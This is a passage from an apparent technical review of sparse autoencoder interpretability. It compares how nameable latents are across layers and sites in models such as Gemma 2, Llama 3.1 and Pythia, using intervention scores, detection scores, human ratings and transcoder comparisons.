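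This projection skips every layer between the latent and the output. The omission matters little for latents in the last few layers, but an early latent may affect the output mostly through the skipped layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 latent whose top projected tokens are all forms of "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary", so the projected tokens misdescribe the latent's effect on the output.

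Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, find that in shallow layers the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the latent, in which case projection only restates the input. They find that projection comes closer to the real effect in deep layers, while in middle layers neither projection nor the activating text reliably describes the effect.

### Intervening and scoring the description

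An intervention measures the effect directly. Paulo and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Collect 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the latent, with eight from each fifth of its activation range. Cut each passage off after the first token on which the latent is active.
2. On ten of the passages, amplify the latent at the last token and record which next tokens gain the most probability. Llama 3.1 8B reads this record and writes a short name, such as "numbers".
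3. On the other 30, let Gemma 2 9B write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified from the last prompt token onwards.
4. Give each resulting text to a scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of the named property. Record how probable the scorer finds the name.

The intervention score is the average gain in the name's log probability:

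$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage, $z$ is the name, $i$ is a text written with the intervention and $g$ is one written without it. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.01 after the amplified text and 0.002 after the normal text, the gain is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. A score near zero means the name fits both texts about equally well.

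The amplification strength has to be the same for every latent. Strong enough amplification makes the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, which makes almost any latent easy to name. Arad and colleagues give the example of a layer 22 latent for hair. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a higher strength it repeated "hair" over and over.

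Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $p$ and its probabilities under the intervention $p_I$:

$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions don't change and grows as they move apart. For each latent, a binary search adjusts the amplification until the divergence is within about 10% of a target. This step is especially necessary for comparing layers, because the same amplification could barely alter the predictions at one layer and overwhelm them at another. A depth profile would then partly measure the size of the effect instead of how easy it is to describe.

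However, matching on KL divergence requires a larger push for a latent with little influence, perhaps larger than any activation it reaches on real text. The latent's name would then describe its effect at a strength that doesn't occur on real text. Removing a latent, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the apostrophe latent, tests its effect at its ordinary strength.

### Why closeness to the output is not enough

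In Gemma 2 9B, the average intervention score was higher in later layers, whereas fuzzing and detection scores stayed level after the first few layers. Paulo and colleagues think the intervention score probably rises because later layers are closer to the output. However, any direction near the unembedding matrix might promote a coherent set of words, in which case the rise would not be evidence of what the SAE has learned.

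One baseline is an SAE with 131,072 random directions that uses only the 50 most active on each token. These directions scored low even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make an effect describable. A second baseline keeps the trained latents but shuffles their names. At layer 32, the latents scored clearly higher with their own names than with shuffled ones, so the scorer wasn't simply favouring certain names.

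Random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly ignores this structure. The principal components of the layer's activations would be a harder test. Still, the result is consistent with closeness to the output making an organised direction's effect easier to see without creating the organisation.

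Paulo and colleagues also compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores for the same latents. At layer 32 the correlation was slightly negative, so latents with worse input-side descriptions tended to have slightly better output-side ones. Early layers showed little correlation because nearly all their intervention scores were small. Layer 41, the last, also showed little correlation, and they found no clear reason. The reputation latent is therefore not an isolated case, but because the correlation is weak, a low fuzzing score is a poor way to find latents like it.

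### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote several descriptions of each latent and compared them. One came from the text that activates the latent most strongly, another from vocabulary projection, and a third from an intervention called TokenChange. For this intervention, they amplified the latent on 32 random snippets, averaged the change in each token's score, and gave the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest averages and the 20 with the lowest. Because the snippets are random, TokenChange measures the latent's general effect, while Paulo and colleagues measured its effect only in contexts where it was already active.

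To test a description, the team generated 12 texts by having the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the latent, with KL divergence held at 0.25 or 0.5. They did the same for two other latents chosen at random, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the description. Each latent passes or fails, so the average is a nameable share, though guessing alone would produce a share of about one third.

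In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, 49% of descriptions based on activating text passed, compared with 57% of those based on projection and 55% of those based on TokenChange. Suppose the judge either recognises the right set or guesses. The share it recognises is then

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 35\%$$

for projection and about 24% for activating text. The advantage of output-based descriptions doesn't extend to every model. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, all three methods passed between 43% and 44% of the time, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the results for that model noisy.

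Descriptions based on projection did worse on this test in early layers and improved gradually with depth, consistent with the rise in intervention scores. But projection is less accurate in early layers, so the improvement reflects both the latents and the method used to name them.

The team also compared, by hand, two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma latents, one from activating text and one from projection. The descriptions had passed both an input test and the output test. The two were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two were more informative when combined. For example, one latent was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

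Output-side naming also changes the denominator of the nameable share. A latent that is never active on the sample text has no input-side examples, but projection still gives it a list of tokens. A study that counts output-side names among all latents and input-side names among live ones is therefore comparing shares of different populations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these token lists to write prompts for supposedly dead latents in Gemma 2 2B, and activated 62% of the residual-stream ones. Across the residual stream and the MLPs, most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show that the latents matter in ordinary text.

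Some latents will fail any test of this kind, regardless of their layer. For example, a latent that represents a token's position in the text may not promote any coherent set of words.

### Input latents and output latents

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using residual-stream dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Both of their scores start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction projects to most strongly. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the latent and find the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is

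$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplify the latent on the prompt "In my experience," and look up the best-ranked token from $\ell$. They multiply its probability $p$ by a factor that depends on its rank $r$ in the vocabulary $V$, and compare the result with and without the intervention:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

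Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Latents rarely scored high on both. For example, the "primary" latent scored 0.82 on input and 0.000005 on output, while the "hair" latent scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output.

Neither score measures whether a description of a latent is accurate, so these results don't show that latents between the two regions can't be named. An input score is high only if the latent promotes the same tokens that activate it. A latent active on many legal terms could have an accurate name and still score zero because its projected tokens are different words. Abstract latents, which the three-part picture places in the middle layers, would usually score low because of how the score is defined.

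The output scores of early latents have a similar weakness. Amplifying the "primary" latent produced "school", an effect with a simple explanation, but the score barely changed because "school" was not among the top projected tokens shown for that latent. Arad and colleagues also used the same amplification factor at every layer instead of matching KL divergence. Their profile is good evidence that late latents directly promote the tokens they project to, but it doesn't show that early latents have no describable effect.

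The output score was designed for steering, which means amplifying a latent to push the model's text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's 20 projected tokens appeared in the steered text. The average across all layers was 0.5 to 0.6 per text, rising to between 1.1 and 1.4 for latents with output scores above 0.9. Latents from late layers averaged about 0.8, and the same filter raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Depth is therefore only a rough guide, since many late latents also have weak effects on the tokens they project to.

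Liu and colleagues tried the filter on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and saw no such gain. They used a different model size, judge and method of choosing the amplification, so their result limits how widely the finding applies but does not refute it.

### What happens when an agent revises the descriptions

The methods so far write each description only once. Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes an input description, an output description and an explanation of how the two connect. It tests each of these and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. They ran it on 250 latents, 50 from each of five layers, in Gemma 2 2B's residual-stream dictionaries, which have 16,384 latents each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both the writer and the main judge.

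Their output score measures how much of a latent's effect the description covers. Let $\Delta_v$ be the change in token $v$'s logit when the agent amplifies the latent, and let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the 30 tokens that rise and fall the most. The judge sets $a_v$ to 1 if the token fits the description and 0 if it doesn't:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta_v - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}$$

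A description scores 0.6 if it covers 70% of the total rise but also fits tokens whose falls add up to 10% of that total. Without subtracting the falls, a vague description such as "common English words" could score well by covering everything. The passing score is 0.5. For a joint pass, the input description and the account of the connection must also pass.

| Layer | Output score, first draft | Output score, revised | Joint pass, first draft | Joint pass, revised |
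|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 10% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.313 | 0.714 | 6% | 74% |
| 12 | 0.276 | 0.664 | 6% | 74% |
| 18 | 0.338 | 0.719 | 4% | 78% |
| 24 | 0.468 | 0.697 | 14% | 90% |

The first drafts score twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0. After revision, the two layers differ by only 0.015, and scores show no trend across the five layers. Scores for TokenChange, which makes a single attempt, rise even more steeply than those of the first drafts, from 0.108 at layer 0 to 0.461 at layer 24 on 100 of the same latents. Much of the variation by layer in output-side scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to find a good description rather than whether one exists.

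The revised scores warrant some caution because the agent can change the test as well as the description. It can choose new prompts, another token position or a different amplification strength, and it selects its final answer using the same scores the study reports. With up to ten attempts, some improvement would occur by luck. Running the agent on random directions would show how much of the revised score the procedure can produce on its own. The choice of judge seems a smaller problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same evidence, agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on output descriptions.

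The levelling also didn't fully replicate in a second model. In Qwen3-1.7B, with 20 latents per layer, the revised output score was 0.446 at layer 0, 0.176 at layer 7 and 0.573 at layer 27. When the agent could use lessons from its earlier work on Gemma, the layer 7 score rose to 0.327 but was still the lowest. Liu and colleagues describe their results as a tendency in how recoverable explanations are at each layer, and warn against concluding that every deep latent is a better target for intervention.

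For 215 of the 250 Gemma latents, both the input and the output description passed. The two descriptions had the same meaning in only 29% of these cases. In 64% they differed but were recognisably related, as with a layer 12 latent that is active on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the other 7% no connection was apparent. One layer 0 latent responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". An input-side score would count this latent as named, although the name doesn't indicate its effect on the output.

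### Counting either kind of name

Activations alone aren't enough to name a latent by its effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that two models could respond identically on all observed text and still respond differently to an intervention that pushes activations in a direction not found in that text. In four pairs of models and SAEs, they predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of an answer. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a regression of the output on the latent's activity. The regression's figure may be low partly because it used only the last token's activity and so predicted no change in some cases.

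A study that wants to count both kinds of name therefore has to run both tests on the same latents. The following counts are invented, with 100 latents in each layer:

| | Output-side name | No output-side name |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, input-side name | 20 | 45 |
| Early layer, no input-side name | 5 | 30 |
| Late layer, input-side name | 15 | 30 |
| Late layer, no input-side name | 30 | 25 |

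The direction of the depth profile depends on which names count:

| What counts as nameable | Early layer | Late layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input-side name | 65% | 45% | −20 points |
| An output-side name | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| Either | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Both | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

Counting only input-side names would make latents in late layers look much harder to name than those in early layers, and output-side names alone would show the opposite. If either kind of name counts, the layers have nearly equal shares of nameable latents. Real profiles need not level out like this. In GPT-2 Small, the hand-rated nameable share fell with depth even though the raters could see the promoted tokens.

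The share of latents with at least one name can't be calculated from separate depth profiles for input-side and output-side names. If 45% of late latents have an input-side name and 45% have an output-side name, the share with at least one could be anywhere from 45%, if they are the same latents, to 90%, if none overlap. If the two kinds of name were independent, the share would be $1 - 0.55 \times 0.55$, or about 70%. The slight negative correlation at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B suggests the real share there may be a little higher than independence would predict.

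Accepting either name also gives a meaningless latent two chances to pass. If the input test passes 5% of such latents and the output test is a choice among three sets of texts, the combined rate is

$$1 - 0.95 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 37\%$$

Most of that comes from the output test, so a combined profile needs a stricter output test. Requiring the judge to pick the right set in each of three independent trials would cut the chance of passing that test by guessing to about 4%, and the combined rate to about 9%.

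## Comparing the residual stream, MLP and attention outputs

Few studies compare sites directly, and most of the differences they report are small. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents from the residual stream score slightly higher than those from the MLP output. In two other models, human raters, who usually didn't know the site, found no difference between the residual stream, MLP output and attention output, but they rated too few latents to detect a small difference. The largest gap is between transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs, but these differ in both input and training goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the site or the method.

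### What a fair comparison of sites needs

As in a comparison of layers, the dictionaries should come from the same model and have the same design, training text, number of latents and L0. They should also come from the same layer. Comparing sites raises a few further problems.

With the same number of active latents (L0), an SAE has to describe far more in the residual stream than in an MLP output. The residual stream after layer 20, for example, is the sum of the embedding, 21 attention outputs and 21 MLP outputs, and the MLP output of layer 20 is just one of those terms. The residual-stream SAE could be allowed more active latents until both SAEs reproduce the same fraction of their input, but a higher L0 usually lowers interpretability scores. Both choices can skew the comparison, so the safest approach is again to compare the sites at several values of L0.

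The information an explainer needs differs by site. An attention latent may be active on one token because of another token much earlier in the text, and a snippet that highlights only the active token doesn't identify the earlier one. The number of dead latents can also differ between sites, so the sites may rank differently depending on whether the nameable share is calculated over all latents or only live ones.

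The right site also depends on the question. A residual-stream dictionary shows how readable the model's state is at a given depth, but not how much of what a single layer adds people can name, because most of that state comes from earlier layers.

### Residual and MLP dictionaries in Llama 3.1 8B

Paulo and colleagues scored latents from two sets of Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, one trained on the residual stream and one on MLP outputs. The median detection score was 0.83 for the residual stream, with quartiles of 0.68 and 0.85, and 0.79 for the MLP outputs, with quartiles of 0.64 and 0.85. Straight-line interpolation between these values gives the following shares:

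| Detection threshold | Residual stream | MLP output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 0.79 | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| 0.83 | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 0.85 | 25% | 25% | None |

The same data can show a large advantage for the residual stream, a small one or none, depending on the scoring method and threshold. The 17-point gap is the least trustworthy figure in the table. A quarter of the residual-stream latents scored between 0.83 and 0.85, so raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.85 removes half of those that pass. The gap is steadier with fuzzing scores, whose medians were 0.81 and 0.79. It stays between five and seven points at thresholds from 0.71 to 0.81 and disappears at 0.86, the upper quartile for both sites.

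The residual stream probably leads by about five to seven points at moderate thresholds, which is close to the smallest difference the sample can reliably detect. The paper's comparisons generally use a little over 500 latents. With 500 per site, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares near 50% is about six points.

The paper gives the size of these dictionaries as 262,000 latents in one passage and 65,000 in another. This inconsistency matters little for the comparison as long as the dictionaries at both sites were the same size. A difference in L0 would matter more, but the paper lists L0 only for its Gemma dictionaries.

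Paulo and colleagues say that the residual stream also scores higher in Gemma 2 9B, but their table of scores has no row for Gemma's MLP dictionaries, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of the gap could be due to sparsity, because the residual stream dictionaries with 16,384 latents are sparser on average than the MLP dictionaries of the same size. Their L0 averages 38.9, compared with 46.5 for the MLP outputs. In the last 16 layers, the averages are 36 and 48, and the MLP dictionary has the higher L0 in each of those layers.

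### Blinded human ratings at three sites

The best-controlled comparison using human ratings comes from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced an SAE that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. To test whether its latents were as interpretable as those of a standard ReLU SAE (the "baseline"), they asked people to rate latents of both kinds from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs.

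In Pythia-2.8B, five raters each judged one latent from every combination of three sites, five layers and two designs, for a total of 150. In Gemma-7B, seven raters judged 192 latents from four layers. The raters saw the latents in random order without being told the layer, site or design. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether some explanation fitted each latent's behaviour, especially on the strongest examples. However, the team rated Gemma's attention latents separately because of a debugging problem, so the raters knew which site those came from.

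The site made no detectable difference to the ratings. A Friedman test, which ranks the sites within matched groups of ratings and checks whether any site tends to rank higher, gave a p-value of 0.92. If the sites were the same, differences at least this large would turn up 92% of the time.

This result rules out only a large difference between sites. Each site had 114 ratings across the two models. If about half the latents at each site were nameable, the 95% margin for the difference between two sites would be about 13 percentage points. The matched design probably narrows that somewhat, but a gap of five to seven points, as in Llama 3.1 8B, could easily go unnoticed. The ratings provide almost no evidence about single layers, because each combination of layer and site had only ten ratings in Pythia-2.8B and 16 in Gemma-7B, with margins of about 44 and 35 points.

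Differences between raters (p = 0.01 across both models) were clearer than differences between sites. So were differences between layers in Gemma-7B (p = 0.003), though there was no steady rise or fall across layers. Layers did not differ detectably in Pythia-2.8B. A comparison that used different raters or layers for each site could therefore easily produce a false difference between sites.

The most useful finding for site comparisons is that the effect of SAE design depended on the site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted no as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, and subtracted the baseline ratings from the Gated ones:

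| Site | Gated minus baseline | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | +0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention output | +0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

If the two sites have the same average across the two designs, these figures imply that the MLP output scores about 0.24 higher than the residual stream with Gated SAEs and about 0.24 lower with baseline SAEs. The order of the sites would then depend on the SAE design. The evidence that the design effect varies by site is only moderate (p = 0.047), but it is a good reason to repeat any site comparison with a second kind of SAE.

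In a similar later study of Gemma 2 9B, five raters judged 405 latents from layers 9, 20 and 31. The latents came from all three sites and three designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU), with dictionaries chosen to have an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. Each site had 135 ratings, only slightly more than in the earlier study. The raters found latents from the three designs about equally interpretable.

A much larger automated test covered 154 dictionaries from the same model. The language model Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents from each dictionary and then simulated their activations. Attention outputs, read before $W_O$, appeared to score lowest of the three sites, and layer 20 appeared to score lowest of the three layers. This is the clearest sign that attention latents are harder to name, but the comparison pools dictionaries with very different L0. Gemini Flash also simulated activations on the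 same text it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores don't measure how well a description predicts activations on new text.

### A release suited to a better comparison

A stronger test could use the 256 dictionaries that *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has dictionaries for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, plus a transcoder for the MLP, in sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. All use the same TopK recipe, which makes it easy to match L0 between sites.

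He et al. assessed the interpretability of latents only in the residual stream, at layers 7, 15 and 23, so their study gives no figure for other sites. GPT-4o read the 20 strongest examples for each of 768 latents, half from TopK SAEs and half from ReLU SAEs, and rated how consistent the examples were from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked a subset by hand and found that about 10% of latents were not interpretable. This implies a nameable share near 90%, which is high but reflects only the strongest activations.

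They do report that residual-stream SAEs generally have the best combination of sparsity and reconstruction. They suggest that this is due to cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each write a small part of the same concept. If so, an SAE on a single MLP or attention output receives only one of those parts, mixed with other activity, and might learn a poor latent for the concept or none at all. An SAE on the residual stream receives the sum of the parts. This could explain a modest naming advantage for the residual stream, although nobody has tested the link.

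If all three sites were given the same detection test, about 800 latents per site would give an 80% chance of finding a seven-point difference between sites in the share of nameable latents, when that share is near 50%. The latents could come from several layers, as long as the number from each layer is the same at every site.

### Attention latents and their source tokens

Attention latents are harder to describe from highlighted text because attention brings in information from elsewhere. For an SAE trained on the joined head outputs before $W_O$, it is possible to calculate where that information came from. The output of head $h$ at position $t$ is a weighted sum over earlier positions and the current one:

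$$z_t^{(h)} = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}^{(h)}\, v_s^{(h)}$$

Here $v_s^{(h)}$ is the value vector that the head computes from the token at position $s$, and $A_{t,s}^{(h)}$ is the attention weight on that token. The encoder direction of latent $i$ splits into one slice $w_{i,h}$ per head. Before the activation function, the latent's input is therefore

$$\sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}^{(h)} \left(w_{i,h} \cdot v_s^{(h)}\right) + b_i$$

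where $b_i$ is the latent's bias. Each term is the contribution of one token through one head. Adding the terms for a token over all heads gives that token's total contribution. Kissane and colleagues call this method direct feature attribution.

The latent described earlier as "16 came before, add 1" is active on "to" in "suspects, aged 16 to". Suppose its input before the bias is 3.0, of which 2.6 comes from "16", 0.3 from "aged" and 0.1 from the other tokens. An explainer shown only "to" highlighted across 40 snippets might call this a preposition latent. If it is also shown "16", "31" and "8" marked as sources, it is much more likely to find the right name.

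Direct feature attribution treats the attention weights as given, so it shows which tokens supplied the information but not why the head put its weight on them. The source token may also be misleading, because in a middle layer the vector at "16" contains information that earlier attention layers moved there. The head may be copying something about the suspects rather than the number. A researcher can check this by replacing parts of the text, as in the tests on repeated names described earlier.

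The raters of the GPT-2 Small attention latents could see source tokens and judged 288 of 360 (80%) nameable. They did not judge residual-stream or MLP latents, so we can't use this figure to rank the sites, but it shows that attention latents can be nameable when the display includes their sources. By contrast, the standard automated pipeline highlights only the tokens on which a latent is active.

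A fair comparison could score each attention latent twice, with and without its source tokens. If the share of nameable latents rises sharply when the explainer is shown the source tokens, the ordinary score was low because the display left them out. If the share barely changes, the latents are probably hard to name for another reason. The scorer needs the same information as the explainer both times. Otherwise, a correct description that mentions an earlier number could fail because the number isn't in the scorer's snippet.

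### Dead latents at each site

In Pythia-2.8B, dictionaries trained on MLP outputs have the fewest dead latents in most layers, according to the percentages of live latents that Rajamanoharan and colleagues report. The dead latents that Cunningham and colleagues found in MLP dictionaries in 2023 had made these dictionaries look like the hardest to train, but the later results show that this is not a fixed property of MLPs.

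The table shows Gated SAEs, with L0 in brackets. I chose the entries by matching L0 as closely as possible within each layer. The attention and MLP dictionaries have 131,072 latents, while the residual-stream ones have 32,768.

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% (70) | 100% (67) | 100% (71) |
| 12 | 74% (65) | 98% (56) | 83% (53) |
| 16 | 81% (39) | 99% (38) | 78% (38) |
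| 20 | 86% (37) | 98% (31) | 65% (39) |
| 28 | 72% (51) | 99% (48) | 41% (47) |

The residual stream has the lowest percentage from layer 16 onwards, even though its dictionaries are only a quarter the size of the attention and MLP dictionaries. The paper also includes a layer-16 residual-stream dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 46. Only 38% of its latents are live, compared with 81% for attention and 99% for the MLP output at the same size. The three sites rank in the same order for the baseline SAEs at that layer, so the Gated design isn't the cause.

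These differences alone can make the nameable share vary with layer. If people could name 60% of live latents at every site and layer, the nameable share of all latents would stay between 59% and 60% at the MLP output from layer 4 to layer 28. Over the same layers, it would fall from 58% to 43% at the attention output and from 60% to 25% in the residual stream.

It is less clear why the sites differ. One possible reason is that activity at some sites lies mostly in a few directions. A latent that starts training in a direction with almost no activity may never become active. The starting values, the learning rate and the method for reviving dead latents would then matter more at those sites. He and colleagues report that dead latents were rarely a problem in their Llama dictionaries, even without an extra training term to revive them. They aimed for about 10% of latents to be inactive over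 100,000 tokens. A high number of dead latents is therefore better treated as a fault in a particular dictionary than as a property of the site.

### Transcoders compared with MLP-output SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs on MLP outputs with transcoders. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

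where $x$ is the MLP's input and the $W_{\text{skip}}$ term is the direct linear path. Within each model, the dictionaries had the same number of latents and the same training text. Llama 3.1 70B described the latents and scored about 500 from each dictionary for detection, and 50 for simulation. With 32 active latents per token, the average scores were:

| Model | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE | Simulation: skip transcoder |
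|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scores higher than the SAE on both detection and fuzzing in every model. Even the smallest detection gap, 3.8 points in Gemma 2 2B, is larger than chance would normally produce with 500 latents per dictionary. Descriptions of transcoder latents also stay more accurate on weak activations, where descriptions of SAE latents deteriorate faster.

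The size of the gap depends on sparsity. In Pythia-160M, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 64 widened the gap from about 11 points to 14, as the SAE's detection score fell to 67.2% while the skip transcoder's stayed at 81.1%. The gap is smaller in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B than in the Pythia models, but those models also differ in design, training data and dictionary size, so this isn't good evidence that the gap shrinks with scale.

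The reason transcoders score higher is less clear, because the comparison changes both the site the encoder reads and the training goal. Transcoders read the MLP's input, which is a normalised copy of the residual stream. If residual-stream activations are generally easier to describe, as the Llama 3.1 8B results weakly suggest, that would raise transcoders' scores regardless of what they learn to predict.

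Three dictionaries at the same layer would separate the two explanations:

| Dictionary | Reads | Reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Input SAE | MLP input | MLP input |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output |
| Output SAE | MLP output | MLP output |

The input SAE and the transcoder read the same vector, so comparing them would show the effect of the training goal, while comparing the two SAEs would show the effect of the site. Dunefsky and colleagues made the first comparison in 2024 and concluded that transcoders were at least on par with SAEs for human interpretability. The large gaps in the table go beyond that conclusion, which suggests that part of those gaps comes from the site.

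Researchers also have to weigh a high naming score against how well the dictionary replaces the MLP. In Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, an ordinary transcoder had a detection score of 78.7%, well above the SAE's, but replacing the MLP output with its prediction raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. The skip transcoder raised it by only 0.73%. Its improvement comes from the linear path, which has no latents to name. The nameable share of a skip transcoder therefore describes only the part of the MLP that the latents handle, and researchers should also report how much the linear path contributes.

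The practical advice in the transcoder paper is sensible, even though the cause is uncertain. Someone who wants readable latents for an MLP's computation will probably do better with a skip transcoder than with an SAE on the MLP's output. Paulo and colleagues also suggest training transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs when covering several layers, citing earlier work which found that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones.

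### Latents carried forward in the residual stream

Neighbouring residual-stream dictionaries are probably similar because information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. Adding up nameable latents over all layers could therefore count the same information many times.

Carried-forward latents can also make a layer look more interpretable than its own computation is. Suppose 70% of the latents at a late layer describe information from earlier layers, and people can name 70% of these. The other 30% describe something that the layer has just added, and people can name only 30% of them. The nameable share of the dictionary is

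$$0.70 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 58\%,$$

almost twice the share for the new latents. If an MLP dictionary at the same layer has a share of 40%, the residual stream looks easier to read, even though its new latents are harder to name.

The same effect blurs changes with depth. Let $c$ be the fraction of latents carried forward from one layer to the next, $n_\ell$ the nameable share among the new latents at layer $\ell$, and $s_\ell$ the share for the whole dictionary. If carried-forward latents keep their names and are a representative sample of the previous dictionary, then

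$$s_\ell = c\,s_{\ell-1} + (1-c)\,n_\ell$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.9 and the nameable share is 60% up to layer 19 of a 42-layer model, but people can name only 30% of new latents from layer 20 onwards. The measured share in the residual stream is then 57% at layer 20, 48% at layer 24 and 33% at the last layer, so an abrupt halving among new latents appears as a gradual decline.

The flat profile of Gemma 2 9B comes from the residual stream, so it shows that the model's state stays about equally describable after the first few layers. It is much weaker evidence that people can describe what each later layer does. The share of nameable latents could fall more steeply in the MLP and attention outputs, but no published comparison has measured it there at every layer of that model with the same test.

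Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, offer a way to remove much of the carried-forward information before training. They choose several layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts each chosen layer's activation from the previous one. The SAE then learns only from what the map fails to predict:

$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \left(A_m h^{(m)} + b_m\right)$$

Here $h^{(m)}$ is the residual-stream vector at the $m$-th chosen layer, and $A_m$ and $b_m$ are the fitted map. The team used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and layers spaced four to eight apart in Gemma 2 9B. The maps explained a large fraction of the variation at the later layer, though in Gemma this fraction fell as the distance between layers grew. Much of what an ordinary SAE describes at a late layer is therefore predictable from the residual stream several layers earlier.

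Training on the remainder also made the dictionaries less repetitive. In Pythia-1.4B with 80 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a latent's write direction and the most similar other direction was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. With 40 active latents, a text classifier that used only five latents was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. These tests show that the remainder contains organised information, but they don't show whether people can name it.

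Running a detection test on both kinds of dictionary would help answer that question. If the remainder had a much lower nameable share than the full residual stream, many of the stream's nameable latents would be carried forward from earlier layers. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the linear map can remove new computation as well as old information. If a layer rotates or rescales its input, the map can predict the change, which is then missing from the SAE's input. The remainder also combines the work of every layer between the two chosen ones, so with a gap of six layers, the test can't show which of the six produced a latent.

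A simpler check uses existing dictionaries. It pairs each residual-stream latent with the latent in the previous layer's dictionary that has the most similar write direction, then compares where the two are active on the same text. If both the directions and the activations match, the later latent probably represents information carried forward from the previous layer. Reporting the nameable share separately for matched and unmatched latents would show whether the nameable ones mainly represent carried-forward information. Some unmatched latents will also represent such information, because two SAEs can split the same information differently. Training a second SAE on the same layer would show how often latents fail to match even when the information is the same.

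## Finding where the unnamed computation sits

If one layer or site contained most of the unnamed computation, an auditor would know where to look harder. A low nameable share may not identify that place, because it counts every latent equally, even though latents differ greatly in how often and how strongly they are active. The share also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

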